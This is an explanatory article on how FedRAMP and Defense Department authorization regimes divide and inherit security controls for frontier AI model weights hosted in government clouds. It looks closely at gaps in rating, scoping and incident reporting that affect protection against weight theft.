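# Control inheritance under FedRAMP High and DoD Impact Level 6 for hosted frontier model weights

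## The weights, the parties and the two authorization regimes

US agencies use frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, inside commercial clouds that the government has vetted. Suppose an analyst at a civilian agency asks such a model to summarize a folder of procurement files. The request passes through an application that one company sells to the agency and arrives in a "government region", a set of data centers that a second company keeps apart from its commercial ones. A server there runs a model that a third company trained. The agency, the fourth party, manages the analyst's account and has formally accepted the risk of the arrangement. All four share the duty to protect the agency's files and the model on that server. They divide the work through control inheritance, in which each party relies on protections that another has already put in place and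 had an assessor check.

### Model weights

A trained model is stored as a set of very large files containing its weights, the numbers set during training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect them from theft, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. The server uses them to compute an answer to each request. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

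The weights are valuable because a thief who copies them gets the results of the developer's spending without having to repeat it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, lists computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements as what goes into them in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He cites estimated computing costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that a competitor with a stolen copy can reuse it, retrain it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost.

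A company can cancel a leaked password or revoke an encryption key, but it can't disable a stolen copy of model weights, which runs on any suitable hardware without contacting the developer. The original also stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft. SecurityWeek describes advanced intruders who enter, copy the file and leave without altering it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that stolen weights pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download, except that a stolen model may come without any mitigations. The report lists nation-states among the likely thieves.

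The size of the weights helps the defender. Copying two terabytes over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, which gives anyone monitoring the connection time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts this as one of the defender's two main advantages. The other is that a model's traffic is predictable, mostly matrix multiplications and text. However, customers expect to send the model an enormous number of requests every day, and each answer is data that legitimately leaves the server. Serving a model also exposes it more widely than training does, and a government region is a serving environment. *CloakLM* contrasts purpose-built training clusters, whose owners control the configuration tightly, with the rented chips and shared data centers that serve customers from one unchanging copy of the weights.

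### Developer, cloud host, application vendor, agency

The developer is the company that trained the model and owns its weights. The cloud host operates the data centers and cloud services where the weights are stored and run. The application vendor builds a product on the hosted model and sells it to the government. The agency is the customer and decides whether to use the system. In the Defense Department, the equivalent office is the "mission owner".

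Companies often hold more than one of these roles. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and runs a cloud. In other cases, different companies hold the roles. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that Claude, a model developed by Anthropic, reached classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit, which belongs to the application vendor Palantir. In such a case, the developer has the most to lose if the weights are stolen, but may have no contract with the agency and no staff in the data center.

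### Controls, baselines and inheritance

A control is one numbered security requirement from SP 800-53, a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. A typical control, SC-7 (boundary protection), requires an organization to monitor and control communications at the outer edge of its system and at important points inside, but leaves much of the detail open. FedRAMP, the civilian program for vetting cloud services, used to fill in many of the details for such controls. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, it has removed most of those additions and expects providers to define their own, so two clouds can both satisfy SC-7 and still protect their boundaries differently.

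A baseline is the set of controls that a category of system must have. NIST publishes baselines for low, moderate and high impact, and agencies choose among them using a federal standard, FIPS 199. The agency asks what harm would result if its information leaked, changed without permission or became unavailable. According to *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, limited harm means low impact, serious harm means moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm means high. A companion standard, FIPS 200, sets the system's overall level at the highest of the three ratings. The ratings cover harm to the agency's operations and assets and to individuals, so a system that only summarizes published regulations could be rated low, even though the weights behind it would be worth as much to a thief as those behind a high-impact system.

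Inheritance lets one party rely on a protection that another already provides. For example, a cloud host hires guards for its data center, and an assessor checks once that they do their job. The application vendor and the agency then cite that result instead of posting their own guards. A customer responsibility matrix records which party does what for each control. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Defense Department's networks, gives an example with more layers in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Company A offers software on company B's cloud infrastructure, which is housed in company C's data center. The requirements apply to all three, and the company that holds the government contract is responsible for complete compliance. DISA adds that the company on top inherits the security posture of the ones beneath it, "compliance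 or noncompliance", so it inherits their weaknesses as well as their strengths.

### FedRAMP and the authority to operate

The White House budget office set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies could share one standard assessment of a cloud service instead of each repeating the work. The General Services Administration now manages it, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A cloud provider assembles evidence about its service, an independent assessor examines it, and agencies reuse the resulting package.

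This process earns the provider a FedRAMP certification, which doesn't give any agency permission to operate a system. That permission comes from an authority to operate (ATO), in which a named agency official accepts the risk of running a particular system. FedRAMP says that far too many people in and outside government took the older phrase "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that risk had been accepted for the whole government, and it changed the term partly for that reason. The new term is also closer to the statute, which defines such an authorization as a certification that the product has completed FedRAMP's process. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* adds that a commercial cloud service is usually one component of a federal information system, and that the agency is responsible for the system.

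The same reform renamed the levels. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the program's Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 25, 2026. The rules replaced Low, Moderate and High with Classes B, C and D and added an entry-level Class A below them. FedRAMP's guidance to agencies says that a class measures assurance, meaning how much evidence the provider has promised to supply and how often. A company with world-class security may choose a low class simply to keep its prices down. By FedRAMP's account, then, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, is wrong to say that the classes represent the level of security a service provides. The summary also lists Class D as "formerly High", which is useful shorthand, but FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for the impact levels. A Class D label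 on a hosted model's paperwork reveals more about the provider's reporting than about its defenses. For example, a Class D provider must make its first report of a serious incident within 15 minutes.

The changeover is slow, so the old names will remain in use for years. FedRAMP currently has two routes to certification. The older route, Rev5, documents controls from the fifth revision of the NIST catalog, and the newer route, 20x, relies on automated evidence and measured outcomes. The last date below comes from FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, and the others come from its *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

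| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | Early adoption of the new rules begins, on a voluntary basis |
| August 3, 2026 | 20x applications open for Class A |
| August 31, 2026 | 20x applications open for Classes B and C |
| January 1, 2027 | The new rules become mandatory for everyone |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications |
| December 31, 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least this date |

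Class D, the top class, is missing from the 20x rows. In July, FedRAMP (2026) planned a pilot for it in late 2026 and a formal option in early 2027. No service had a 20x Class D certification when Will (2026) reported on the program on November 3 in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. The AI companies' own products had reached Class C at most. Perplexity held the first full 20x Class C certification, OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot Class C, Google's Gemini for Government held a pilot Class B, and Anthropic had begun the process. A cloud that offered a frontier model at Class D in early November therefore relied on a Rev5 certification, and the documents behind it very likely use the term "High", as do the Defense Department's cloud guide and most practitioners.

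### The Defense Department's impact levels

The military adds a second regime on top of the first. DISA assesses a particular cloud offering, never a company as a whole, and grants it a provisional authorization at impact level 2, 4, 5 or 6. The mission owner's own official must then issue an ATO, as in a civilian agency. FIPS 199 also uses the phrase "impact level" for low, moderate and high, but DISA warns that its numbered levels are a Defense Department construct that doesn't apply to FedRAMP baselines.

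**Impact Level 2** covers public information and some nonpublic material of low sensitivity. Users reach it over the internet. A FedRAMP Moderate or High certification is enough, and DISA issues no separate written authorization.

**Impact Level 4** covers controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard. The provider meets either the FedRAMP Moderate baseline plus the department's own additions, or the High baseline plus fewer additions.

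**Impact Level 5** covers controlled information that its owner thinks needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems. It starts from the FedRAMP High baseline and adds requirements from the committee that sets policy for those systems. Its customers are federal agencies and the contractors who run systems for them.

**Impact Level 6** (IL6) is for information classified up to Secret. It also starts from the High baseline, but the host must dedicate an entire infrastructure to it. Users connect through SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network. DISA still expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the host's commercial offering.

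The mission owner always chooses the impact level that fits the department's own information. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a vendor's page, dates the current release of the cloud guide to December 2025, eleven months after the edition described here, so anyone drafting a package should check these definitions against the newer text.

### Level 7 and the agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Oracle joined the list within hours. The announcement names the environments as Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7.

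DISA's guide has no Level 7. It stops at Secret, says that missions above Secret must follow other policies, and refers readers to cloud services offered by the intelligence community. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) had the same limit nine years earlier, and AWS, which hosts military workloads, tells its customers that the guide defines baselines for Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Officials still use the term "IL7". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* quotes Andrew Mapes, then the department's acting deputy chief for digital and AI matters, on plans to extend GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7". The outlet describes IL7 as the level for "highly restricted data", while Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. In practice, it seems to mean anything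 above Secret. A reviewer who sees "IL7" in a proposal has no public list of controls to check it against and should ask which authorization the label refers to and which office issued it.

The number of sets of weights that have moved onto those networks is not public. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling details, but the department gave no dates. The scale of the department's ambition is clearer from GenAI.mil, which drew 1.3 million users in its first five months, at first with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described the eight companies as a mix of open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies. An attacker gains little by stealing weights that a developer has already published. But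 each deployment of a proprietary model on a classified network creates another copy of the weights in a facility that the developer might not run, under rules that sort systems by the sensitivity of the government's information.

Those rules may protect the weights anyway. Guards, locked networks and background checks apply equally to a Secret document and a model file on the same disk. But neither regime bases its levels on the weights, which are what a foreign intelligence service seeking the model would be after, and the developer has to rely on controls that other companies chose and operate. Whoever draws up or judges the division of duties has to determine whether rules written to protect the government's data also protect a developer's weights against theft by a capable state.

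## Decide what the authorization protects

Before anyone can divide up the controls, the agency must rate the information its system will hold, which determines the baseline, and the cloud provider must list the people, systems and services that an assessor will examine. A hosted model's weights usually fall within the assessed area, but neither decision requires anyone to ask how much harm the theft of those weights would do.

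### Rating information by harm

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) has agencies rate the harm that could follow from a loss of confidentiality (a leak), integrity (an unauthorized change) or availability (an outage). Agencies rate each loss separately for every type of information.

One of NIST's examples resembles the analyst's procurement folder. A contracting office's acquisition system holds routine administrative records and sensitive contract information from before the office invites bids.

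| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Administrative records | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The system takes the highest value in each column, the "high water mark", so its overall level is moderate.

The rater also has to decide how to classify the weights of the model that summarizes the contracts, because FIPS 199 is much older than any frontier model and NIST's accompanying catalog of information types rests on a reference model from October 2007. If the weights count as part of a program, they get no separate rating, because NIST doesn't rate running programs. It assumes, "in the interest of simplification", that the ratings of the information already reflect the worst case. If the weights count as system information, like password files and routing tables, NIST requires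 protection that matches the most sensitive user information on the system. In both cases, the protection the weights get depends on the rating of the agency's information.

The rater could also treat the weights as proprietary information, which NIST lists as an example of an information type. The agency would then have to rate them by the harm to itself. If a thief copies the weights, the original keeps running, so the agency's work may continue as before, and an honest rater could write "low". The developer would reach a different rating under the same standard, which NIST suggests that private companies in critical infrastructure consider using. The developer might have spent $200 million on computing for the model, and NIST lists major financial loss as an example of high impact.

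An agency has some discretion to rate the weights higher. NIST tells agencies to apply the definitions "within the context of each organization and the overall national interest", and a foreign state's possession of a stolen frontier model plausibly affects the national interest. But the levels are defined in terms of harm to operations, assets and individuals, so the agency would still have to identify such a harm.

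In another of NIST's examples, managers use their judgment to raise a rating. A power plant's control system has a low confidentiality rating because its sensor data doesn't need to be kept secret and its administrative records are rated low. The plant's managers raise the system's rating to moderate because disclosing system-level information or processing functions could harm the system. An agency could do the same for weights, but FIPS 199 doesn't require it. The standard doesn't apply to classified information or national security systems.

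### The 2026 scope rule

The provider makes this decision under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026). Its central rule, MAS-CSO-IIR, requires the provider to identify every information resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. These resources make up the offering that FedRAMP certifies. Providers with existing Rev5 certifications have until their first independent assessment that starts after January 1, 2027, to comply, so packages that follow the older boundary guidance will circulate for much of 2027.

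FedRAMP stopped using the word "boundary" because the term has a different meaning in an agency's ATO. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), an early draft of the rule, explains that an agency's system boundary always includes resources beyond the provider's service.

FedRAMP (2026) defines most of the rule's terms broadly. "Handle" means any possible action with information, and "information resources" include staff, equipment and code. "Federal customer data" is much narrower. It means electronic material that an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service, and according to a note, it "ONLY ever refers to data owned by federal agency customers".

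The developer's weights don't meet that definition, because the agency neither supplied nor owns them. They are in scope because they can affect the agency's data. The server uses the weights to summarize the analyst's files, so someone who alters the weights can falsify the summary, and someone who deletes them can interrupt the service. Exposure of the weights is a less direct threat. A thief could privately test a stolen copy to find a prompt that makes the model leak or distort an agency's files, then try that prompt on the agency's service.

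Assessors therefore examine the weights as a possible route to the agency's files. They have good reason to ask who can change the weights, but less reason to ask who can copy them, particularly for a copy in storage that agency data never reaches.

### Reporting a theft

FedRAMP uses the statutory definition of an incident, which includes anything that unlawfully jeopardizes the confidentiality of information or of an information system, so stealing weights clearly qualifies. But providers have to report only a "FedRAMP reportable incident", which is one that affects or is likely to affect the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

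Suppose an intruder steals a storage administrator's password and copies the model from a storage area that holds nothing else. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* requires the provider to promptly evaluate whether the theft has affected agency data or is likely to. If the provider concludes that it hasn't and isn't likely to, the process ends, and the provider owes no report to FedRAMP or the agencies, even at Class D.

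A provider can't always rule out harm to agency data, because an intruder who takes the weights from a running server can probably read the requests on it too. That exposure makes the theft reportable. The loss of the weights doesn't make the report more urgent, because FedRAMP has providers rate an incident from N1 to N5 by its effect on agencies, or treat it as N5 if they skip the rating. A Class D provider has 15 minutes to report anything rated N3 or higher and an hour for the rest. A theft that exposed a handful of prompts along with an entire frontier model would probably be an N2, the rating for the compromise of "an extremely limited amount and type of federal customer data", so the provider would have an hour to report it.

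The time limit for reporting starts only when the provider concludes that it has to report. FedRAMP wrote in its June 2026 notice, *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, that a provider could regularly wait days before evaluating incidents without violating the procedures, though its customers might reconsider using it. The final rule requires prompt evaluation, which FedRAMP defines as "without unnecessary delay".

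In *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*, an alert reposted on Mondaq, the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the new test "significantly narrower" than the old one. The old test included any actual or potential loss of confidentiality in the cloud service itself, so a provider would have struggled to argue that it excluded stolen weights. Providers with Rev5 certifications can keep using the old procedures until January 1, 2027, and the grace period for switching ends on June 1. For the next few months, whether a host must report a theft of weights may depend on which version of the rules it has adopted.

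FedRAMP keeps the test narrow because it wants reports to help an agency respond to what has happened to its own data. According to the June notice, the reports aren't meant to provide insight into national security matters. Reporting duties under other laws or agreements still apply. In the same notice, FedRAMP dropped the expectation that providers report agency incidents directly to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The affected agency now does that, so if the provider doesn't report an incident to the agency, the agency has no report to pass on.

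The rules require a cloud provider to notify "all affected parties", which FedRAMP defines as federal entities. If a developer's model runs in another company's cloud, the provider could follow the rules exactly and never tell the developer that someone had taken the model's weights. The developer needs a contract term that requires the provider to notify it.

### Separate ratings, contracts and fine-tuned weights

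FedRAMP lets parts of a service carry different ratings. Rule MAS-CSO-FLO in FedRAMP's scope rules requires the provider to document a security category for every information resource, and a note allows the categories to vary with the type of information a resource handles or affects. A provider could therefore give its model store a high confidentiality rating within an otherwise moderate service, and any proposal to rate weights separately could start from that note. However, a store that holds weights and no agency files could also get a lower rating than the rest of the service, since FedRAMP takes its definition of a security category from FIPS 199.

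FedRAMP's note on federal customer data warns providers that agreements with specific agencies may require them to protect additional data. The General Services Administration (GSA) has a new contract clause for AI, effective October 19, 2026, but it does little to protect weights. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause aims to safeguard government data in systems built on large language models. In the June draft, that data meant the model's inputs and outputs, according to another firm, Alston & Bird. The final clause also defines "Background Data", which includes intellectual property that existed before the contract or was developed independently of it. That definition would seem to cover a developer's weights, but in Wiley's account it helps distinguish what is not a government output. The contractor's duty to give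 notice within 72 hours applies to material violations of the clause.

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for that approach during the comment period: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This spares a developer that never handles agency data a good deal of paperwork, but it also means the clause probably won't help the developer if someone steals the weights but not the agency's data.

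Weights fine-tuned, or trained further, on an agency's files need different treatment. A model can memorize passages from its training data, so stealing the fine-tuned copy may amount to stealing some of the files. If a provider thinks this is likely, it must report the theft. FedRAMP (2025) addressed a related risk when it began to prioritize certain AI services. It required those services to guarantee that model information from training on customer data would not leave the customer's environment without the customer's authorization. This guarantee was required only for priority treatment.

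Ownership could settle the matter more firmly. GSA's June draft gave the government ownership of custom developments, according to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had defined that term to include modifications and customization. If an agency's contract contains similar language, fine-tuned weights that the agency stores in the service could themselves count as federal customer data. Fine-tuning often produces a small file of adjustments that the server loads on top of the original weights, so the agency may own that file while the developer still owns the original weights.

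### Weights installed on agency systems

A developer can also give the weights to the agency to run. FedRAMP excludes software that a provider delivers separately for installation on agency systems, unless the provider and agency share responsibility for operating it. This exclusion typically covers phone apps and other client software, but it also seems to cover weights and serving software packaged for an agency's own data center. It may still apply if the agency rents the hardware. FedRAMP's scope guidance excludes independent software that runs in a single customer's cloud account, though the underlying cloud remains in scope. According to a FedRAMP help page, the program does not apply to private cloud deployments.

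For weights delivered this way, no FedRAMP assessor checks how the agency stores the file or who can read it. The agency's own ATO has to cover that, and the developer depends on administrators it doesn't employ. This arrangement may help in one way, because if the license makes the agency pay for a loss, theft of the weights would harm the agency financially, and FIPS 199 counts that harm. A cloud service that controls or communicates with the installed model can remain in FedRAMP's scope if it handles federal information or is likely to affect it, as FedRAMP's 2025 draft spelled out.

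### Controls that protect whatever is in scope

One could object that the ratings hardly matter, because guards, staff screening and network monitoring protect everything in scope, whoever owns it. For instance, monitoring under SC-7 could detect two terabytes of outgoing weights even though nobody rated them.

The objection is right about controls that apply to a whole building or network, but not about requirements that FedRAMP ties to the government's data. For instance, Class D providers must use federally validated cryptographic modules. Schellman's *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a guide by a firm that assesses cloud providers, points out that this requirement now covers only the protection of federal customer data, so the provider may encrypt the weights with an unvalidated module.

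Repair deadlines also depend partly on the harm to agencies. According to Schellman, they are based on whether an attacker can reach the vulnerability from the internet, how likely exploitation is and how badly it would affect customers. A flaw that lets someone copy the weights without touching agency data rates low on customer impact, so the provider can leave it open longer. After 192 days, an open flaw becomes an "accepted vulnerability" with a written justification.

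Access permissions may have a similar weakness. A provider that worries about the accuracy of an agency's summaries will restrict who can change the weights. It has less reason to restrict who can read them, even though read access is enough to steal them. Engineers who deploy the model or debug its servers may have read access that an assessor focused on the agency's files would not question.

### Copies outside the scope

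Even perfect controls in a government region protect only the copy of the weights stored there. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that agencies could use GPT-5.5 in its FedRAMP environment, and Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that GPT-5.6 models had followed by August. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, this environment has more access restrictions than the company's standard enterprise service. OpenAI's other customers use the standard service, and copies of the weights that serve only those customers are outside the assessment scope.

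Additional copies of the model weights fall under other companies' authorizations. FedScoop has reported that OpenAI's models reached agencies through Microsoft's Azure Government, while Anthropic worked with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Each provider defines the scope of its own authorization.

The developer also keeps copies on the clusters where it trained the model and on research systems where its staff test and modify it. A training cluster arguably belongs in scope, but only because an attacker who tampered with the model there before delivery would corrupt the agency's later answers. The rule on third-party resources partly supports this argument. If an outside resource is likely to affect agency data, FedRAMP requires the provider to document how and why it uses the resource, along with its mitigations and compensating controls. The 2025 draft would have put every relevant aspect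 of an uncertified outside service into the assessment. The argument doesn't extend to theft from the training cluster, which leaves the agency's weights unchanged, or to research copies that never go to an agency and so can't affect its data.

A thief needs to steal only one copy of the weights. As a hypothetical example, suppose the weights exist in four places, each with an independent 5 percent chance of theft in a given year. The chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. If better controls cut the risk in the government region to 1 percent, the total falls only to about 15.1 percent. A real attacker would look for the weakest copy, so improving the best-protected one would help even less. The government copy still needs protection, since a weak one would give the attacker another easy target.

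A developer can use a supplement to its certification package to tell agencies how it protects the other copies. FedRAMP allows this if the developer clearly separates the material from the certified offering.

### Four decisions to record

Whoever prepares or reviews the package should settle these questions before sorting the controls:

1. Which copies of the weights exist? Include backups and fine-tuned versions, and note for each copy whether FedRAMP's assessment covers it, only the agency's ATO does, or neither.
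2. Who owns each copy? Take the answer from the contract, and write down who must tell the owner about a theft.
3. What harm would follow? Consider theft, tampering and loss of service separately, and say whether the agency or the developer would suffer it.
4. What rating does that harm support? Use the three FIPS 199 ratings and give the reason for each. If theft would harm only the developer, record that next to the confidentiality rating, because the rating won't reflect it and the developer will have to secure protection by contract.

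## Sort the controls into inherited, shared and customer duties

Once the agency has its baseline and the provider has its scope, someone has to record who carries out each control. The FedRAMP (2026) list for Rev5 Class D, the top level, has 409 controls if each enhancement (a numbered extension such as AC-2(1)) is counted separately. The list matches the old High baseline except that FedRAMP dropped CA-5, which covers plans for fixing known weaknesses. The controls fall into 18 families, such as access control (AC) and physical protection (PE).

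### How a provider makes the matrix

The provider records the division in the CIS/CRM workbook, which combines a control implementation summary with the customer responsibility matrix. The workbook is Appendix J of the system security plan, the document in which a provider describes its service and defenses.

Sorting starts in Appendix A, where the provider fills in a short form and writes a narrative for each control. The form gives the job role that can answer questions, the values the provider chose for open parameters, whether the control is in place and where it originates. FedRAMP's *System Security Plan (SSP)*, a guidance page now kept only for reference, requires these answers to agree with the workbook. If the customer has anything to do, the provider describes the task under the heading "Customer Responsibility" but doesn't have to explain how to do it.

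In its template for High controls, FedRAMP (2023) sorts the origins into seven categories and gives an example of each.

| Control origination | Example |
|---|---|
| Service provider corporate | The company's corporate network looks up internet addresses for the service |
| Service provider system specific | Intrusion detection software runs on the service but not on the corporate network |
| Service provider hybrid | The company scans its corporate network, and scans the service's databases and web applications separately |
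| Configured by customer | The agency enters the range of network addresses that it uses |
| Provided by customer | The agency supplies a single sign-on system for two-factor login |
| Shared | The provider and the agency each run security awareness training |
| Inherited from pre-existing FedRAMP authorization | A software provider relies on the physical protections of the infrastructure provider beneath it |

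The agency has a task under the labels "configured by customer", "provided by customer" and "shared". Under the other four labels, another company does the work. The label "inherited" can mislead because the form uses it only for controls that the provider takes from the company whose service it builds on. The agency also inherits the controls that the provider carries out alone, which the form lists as corporate, system specific or hybrid.

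The organization at each layer sorts the controls again. Knox Systems' *Automated Control Inheritance*, a page from a company that sells a faster method, describes how an application vendor's compliance team does this manually. The team gets the cloud host's workbook, classifies each control as inherited, shared or the vendor's own, and writes a narrative for every control the vendor doesn't inherit. The vendor then gives the agency its own workbook, and the agency repeats the process with that one.

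### When inheritance is valid

Under the template, a provider can claim inheritance only from a service that FedRAMP has authorized. If the provider uses any other service, it is responsible for the control, even when the other company does the work. An independent assessor must also confirm that customers can inherit the controls the provider offers them. Some controls pass to the customer only in a particular use case, which the provider has to describe and the assessor has to check.

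The agency must implement, document and test every control it is responsible for. For a shared control, the provider documents both parts, but its assessor tests only the provider's part. FedRAMP states that a provider isn't responsible for having the agency's part tested. A shared control can therefore pass the provider's assessment even if no one has tested the agency's part.

Each control family begins with a "-1" control that requires a policy and procedures. No provider can fully inherit any of these 18 controls, and it has to describe its own role in each, however small. *Security Control Spotlight*, a training firm's article, describes the maintenance, media protection and physical protection families as "completely inherited" from an approved cloud. That is a fair summary of who secures the building, but it is incorrect for MA-1, MP-1 and PE-1.

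The template contradicts itself on how to describe an inherited control. In one place, the provider is supposed to state what functionality it inherits, but in another, the description "must simply say 'Inherited.'" FedRAMP's guidance page supports the fuller version, which is also safer because a reviewer who sees only "Inherited" can't tell when part of the control is not inherited.

### What survives in the 2026 rules

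FedRAMP is retiring the system security plan and has marked the old template "Use with extreme caution." Under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), a Rev5 provider instead keeps a record that summarizes each control's parameter values, its status and the mechanisms that satisfy it, "including inheritance from another cloud service offering if applicable." The record doesn't have to use the seven origination categories.

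Independent assessors still check every control in the record, including those the provider inherits. They verify that the approach suits the control and validate that it works, and FedRAMP may accept this assessment only from assessors it has recognized (FedRAMP, 2026). The provider remains accountable for the whole package, even if a consultant or software tool produced it.

The rules for the record don't repeat the limit to authorized services, so the limit is less explicit than before. The scope rule on outside resources partly makes up for this. Since November 2, 2026, the public FedRAMP Marketplace has also shown whether each of a service's third-party resources is certified, according to FedRAMP's changelog (2026), so anyone can check the certification of the supposed source of an inherited control.

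FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies to complete an ATO, review the provider's Secure Configuration Guide, and configure the relevant settings. These rules don't include the instruction to implement, document and test each customer control, so it now depends on the agency's own ATO process. A May draft by FedRAMP (2026) would have advised agencies to review the certification packages of the other cloud services their provider uses, but the final rule advises them only to "consider" such resources. An agency that buys a model through an application vendor can follow that advice without opening the cloud host's package.

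Starting January 1, 2027, new Rev5 applicants need the new record, but existing providers can wait until their first independent assessment that starts after August 1, 2027. A provider whose yearly assessment begins each July could therefore keep its old plan until July 2028.

### The Secure Configuration Guide

The Secure Configuration Guide tells customers how to set up a cloud service safely. It began as a supplement to the existing matrix, which *Navigating FedRAMP Rev 5 BIRs in 2026*, from the assessment firm Coalfire, said the requirement was "designed to bolster". By June 16, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) had announced that the guide would replace the workbook, so that providers could explain customer duties without following a control template.

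The guide covers much less than the workbook did. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires instructions for the top-level administrative accounts that control the whole service, and explanations of the security settings that only those accounts can change. It recommends similar explanations for settings that other privileged accounts control. A guide that meets the minimum could omit customer duties that aren't settings, such as an agency's duties to train its users, arrange a backup site and report incidents to the provider, all of which the workbook would list.

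FedRAMP seems aware of the problem, because it promised in the June notice to work with agencies on standard baselines that "clearly separate the responsibilities". Its changelog had recorded no such baseline by November 16. An agency that wants a control-by-control matrix may have trouble insisting on one, because agencies cannot require material beyond what FedRAMP requires unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. An agency can still ask the provider general questions about its package.

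The guide's rules have applied equally to Rev5 and 20x since March, with a grace period that ended on July 1, but their effect differs. A Rev5 provider must still account for each of the 409 controls in its decision record, so a careful agency can rebuild most of the matrix from that record. A 20x provider reports on Key Security Indicators, broad security outcomes that FedRAMP maps to NIST controls, and its record doesn't have to state inheritance control by control. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) partly makes up for this by calling for a provider to keep comparing its use of third-party resources with the original supplier's guidance. For example, an application vendor on AWS would keep checking its setup against AWS's recommendations.

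Class D services continue to rely on Rev5, so the old matrix still applies to a model hosted at that level. *AWS FedRAMP Inheritance*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate, points out that AWS's matrix, the FedRAMP baselines and the certification package are all organized by control.

### Three controls on Databricks and AWS GovCloud

Databricks sells a platform for analyzing data and running AI models. Its government version runs on GovCloud, the government region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), so an agency's deployment has three layers, with AWS at the bottom, Databricks in the middle and the agency on top. Databricks (2024) published a table of the customer's duties under its FedRAMP High authorization, so readers can follow a control through all three layers.

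Databricks can inherit PE-3, physical access control, because AWS runs the data centers, with their guards and locks, and Databricks has no building of its own to protect here. FedRAMP's template uses this same case as its example of inheritance. The agency's table contains no physical controls. Not every control in the family can be inherited this way, however. PE-17 covers alternate work sites, and AWS's guards don't protect a Databricks engineer or an agency analyst who works from home.

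No one in the chain can inherit all of AC-2, account management, because each organization has its own accounts. The control's current text in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* has twelve parts, including approving new accounts, monitoring their use and removing them when people leave. AWS has to do all of this for the engineers who run the servers, Databricks for the staff who run the platform, and the agency for its analysts. The agency assigns access, verifies its users' identities and limits their privileges. It also has to set up delivery of Databricks' audit logs to its own storage and monitor them for new, changed or disabled accounts.

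Responsibility for encrypting stored data (SC-28) depends on where the data sits. Databricks has to protect what its platform stores, using AWS's storage and hardware. The agency must protect the confidentiality and integrity of any data source it connects to the platform, a duty for which Databricks lists SC-28 and its cryptographic enhancement, SC-28(1). Agencies may also manage their own encryption keys, and Databricks ties that option to a single control, SA-9(6), which it marks as a Defense Department addition. A civilian agency that manages its own keys therefore takes on a duty for which the table lists no FedRAMP control, even though the Class D baseline includes SC-12, which covers key management.

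The table lists 85 different FedRAMP controls, about a fifth of the baseline, plus two that apply only to the Defense Department. The true number is higher because one row lists its controls only as "Various".

| Control family | Controls in Class D | Named in Databricks' customer table |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (AC) | 50 | 23 |
| Identification and authentication (IA) | 30 | 21 |
| Contingency planning (CP) | 35 | 11 |
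| System and information integrity (SI) | 35 | 8 |
| Audit and accountability (AU) | 27 | 6 |
| System and communications protection (SC) | 35 | 5 |
| Awareness and training (AT) | 6 | 4 |
| Configuration management (CM) | 34 | 4 |
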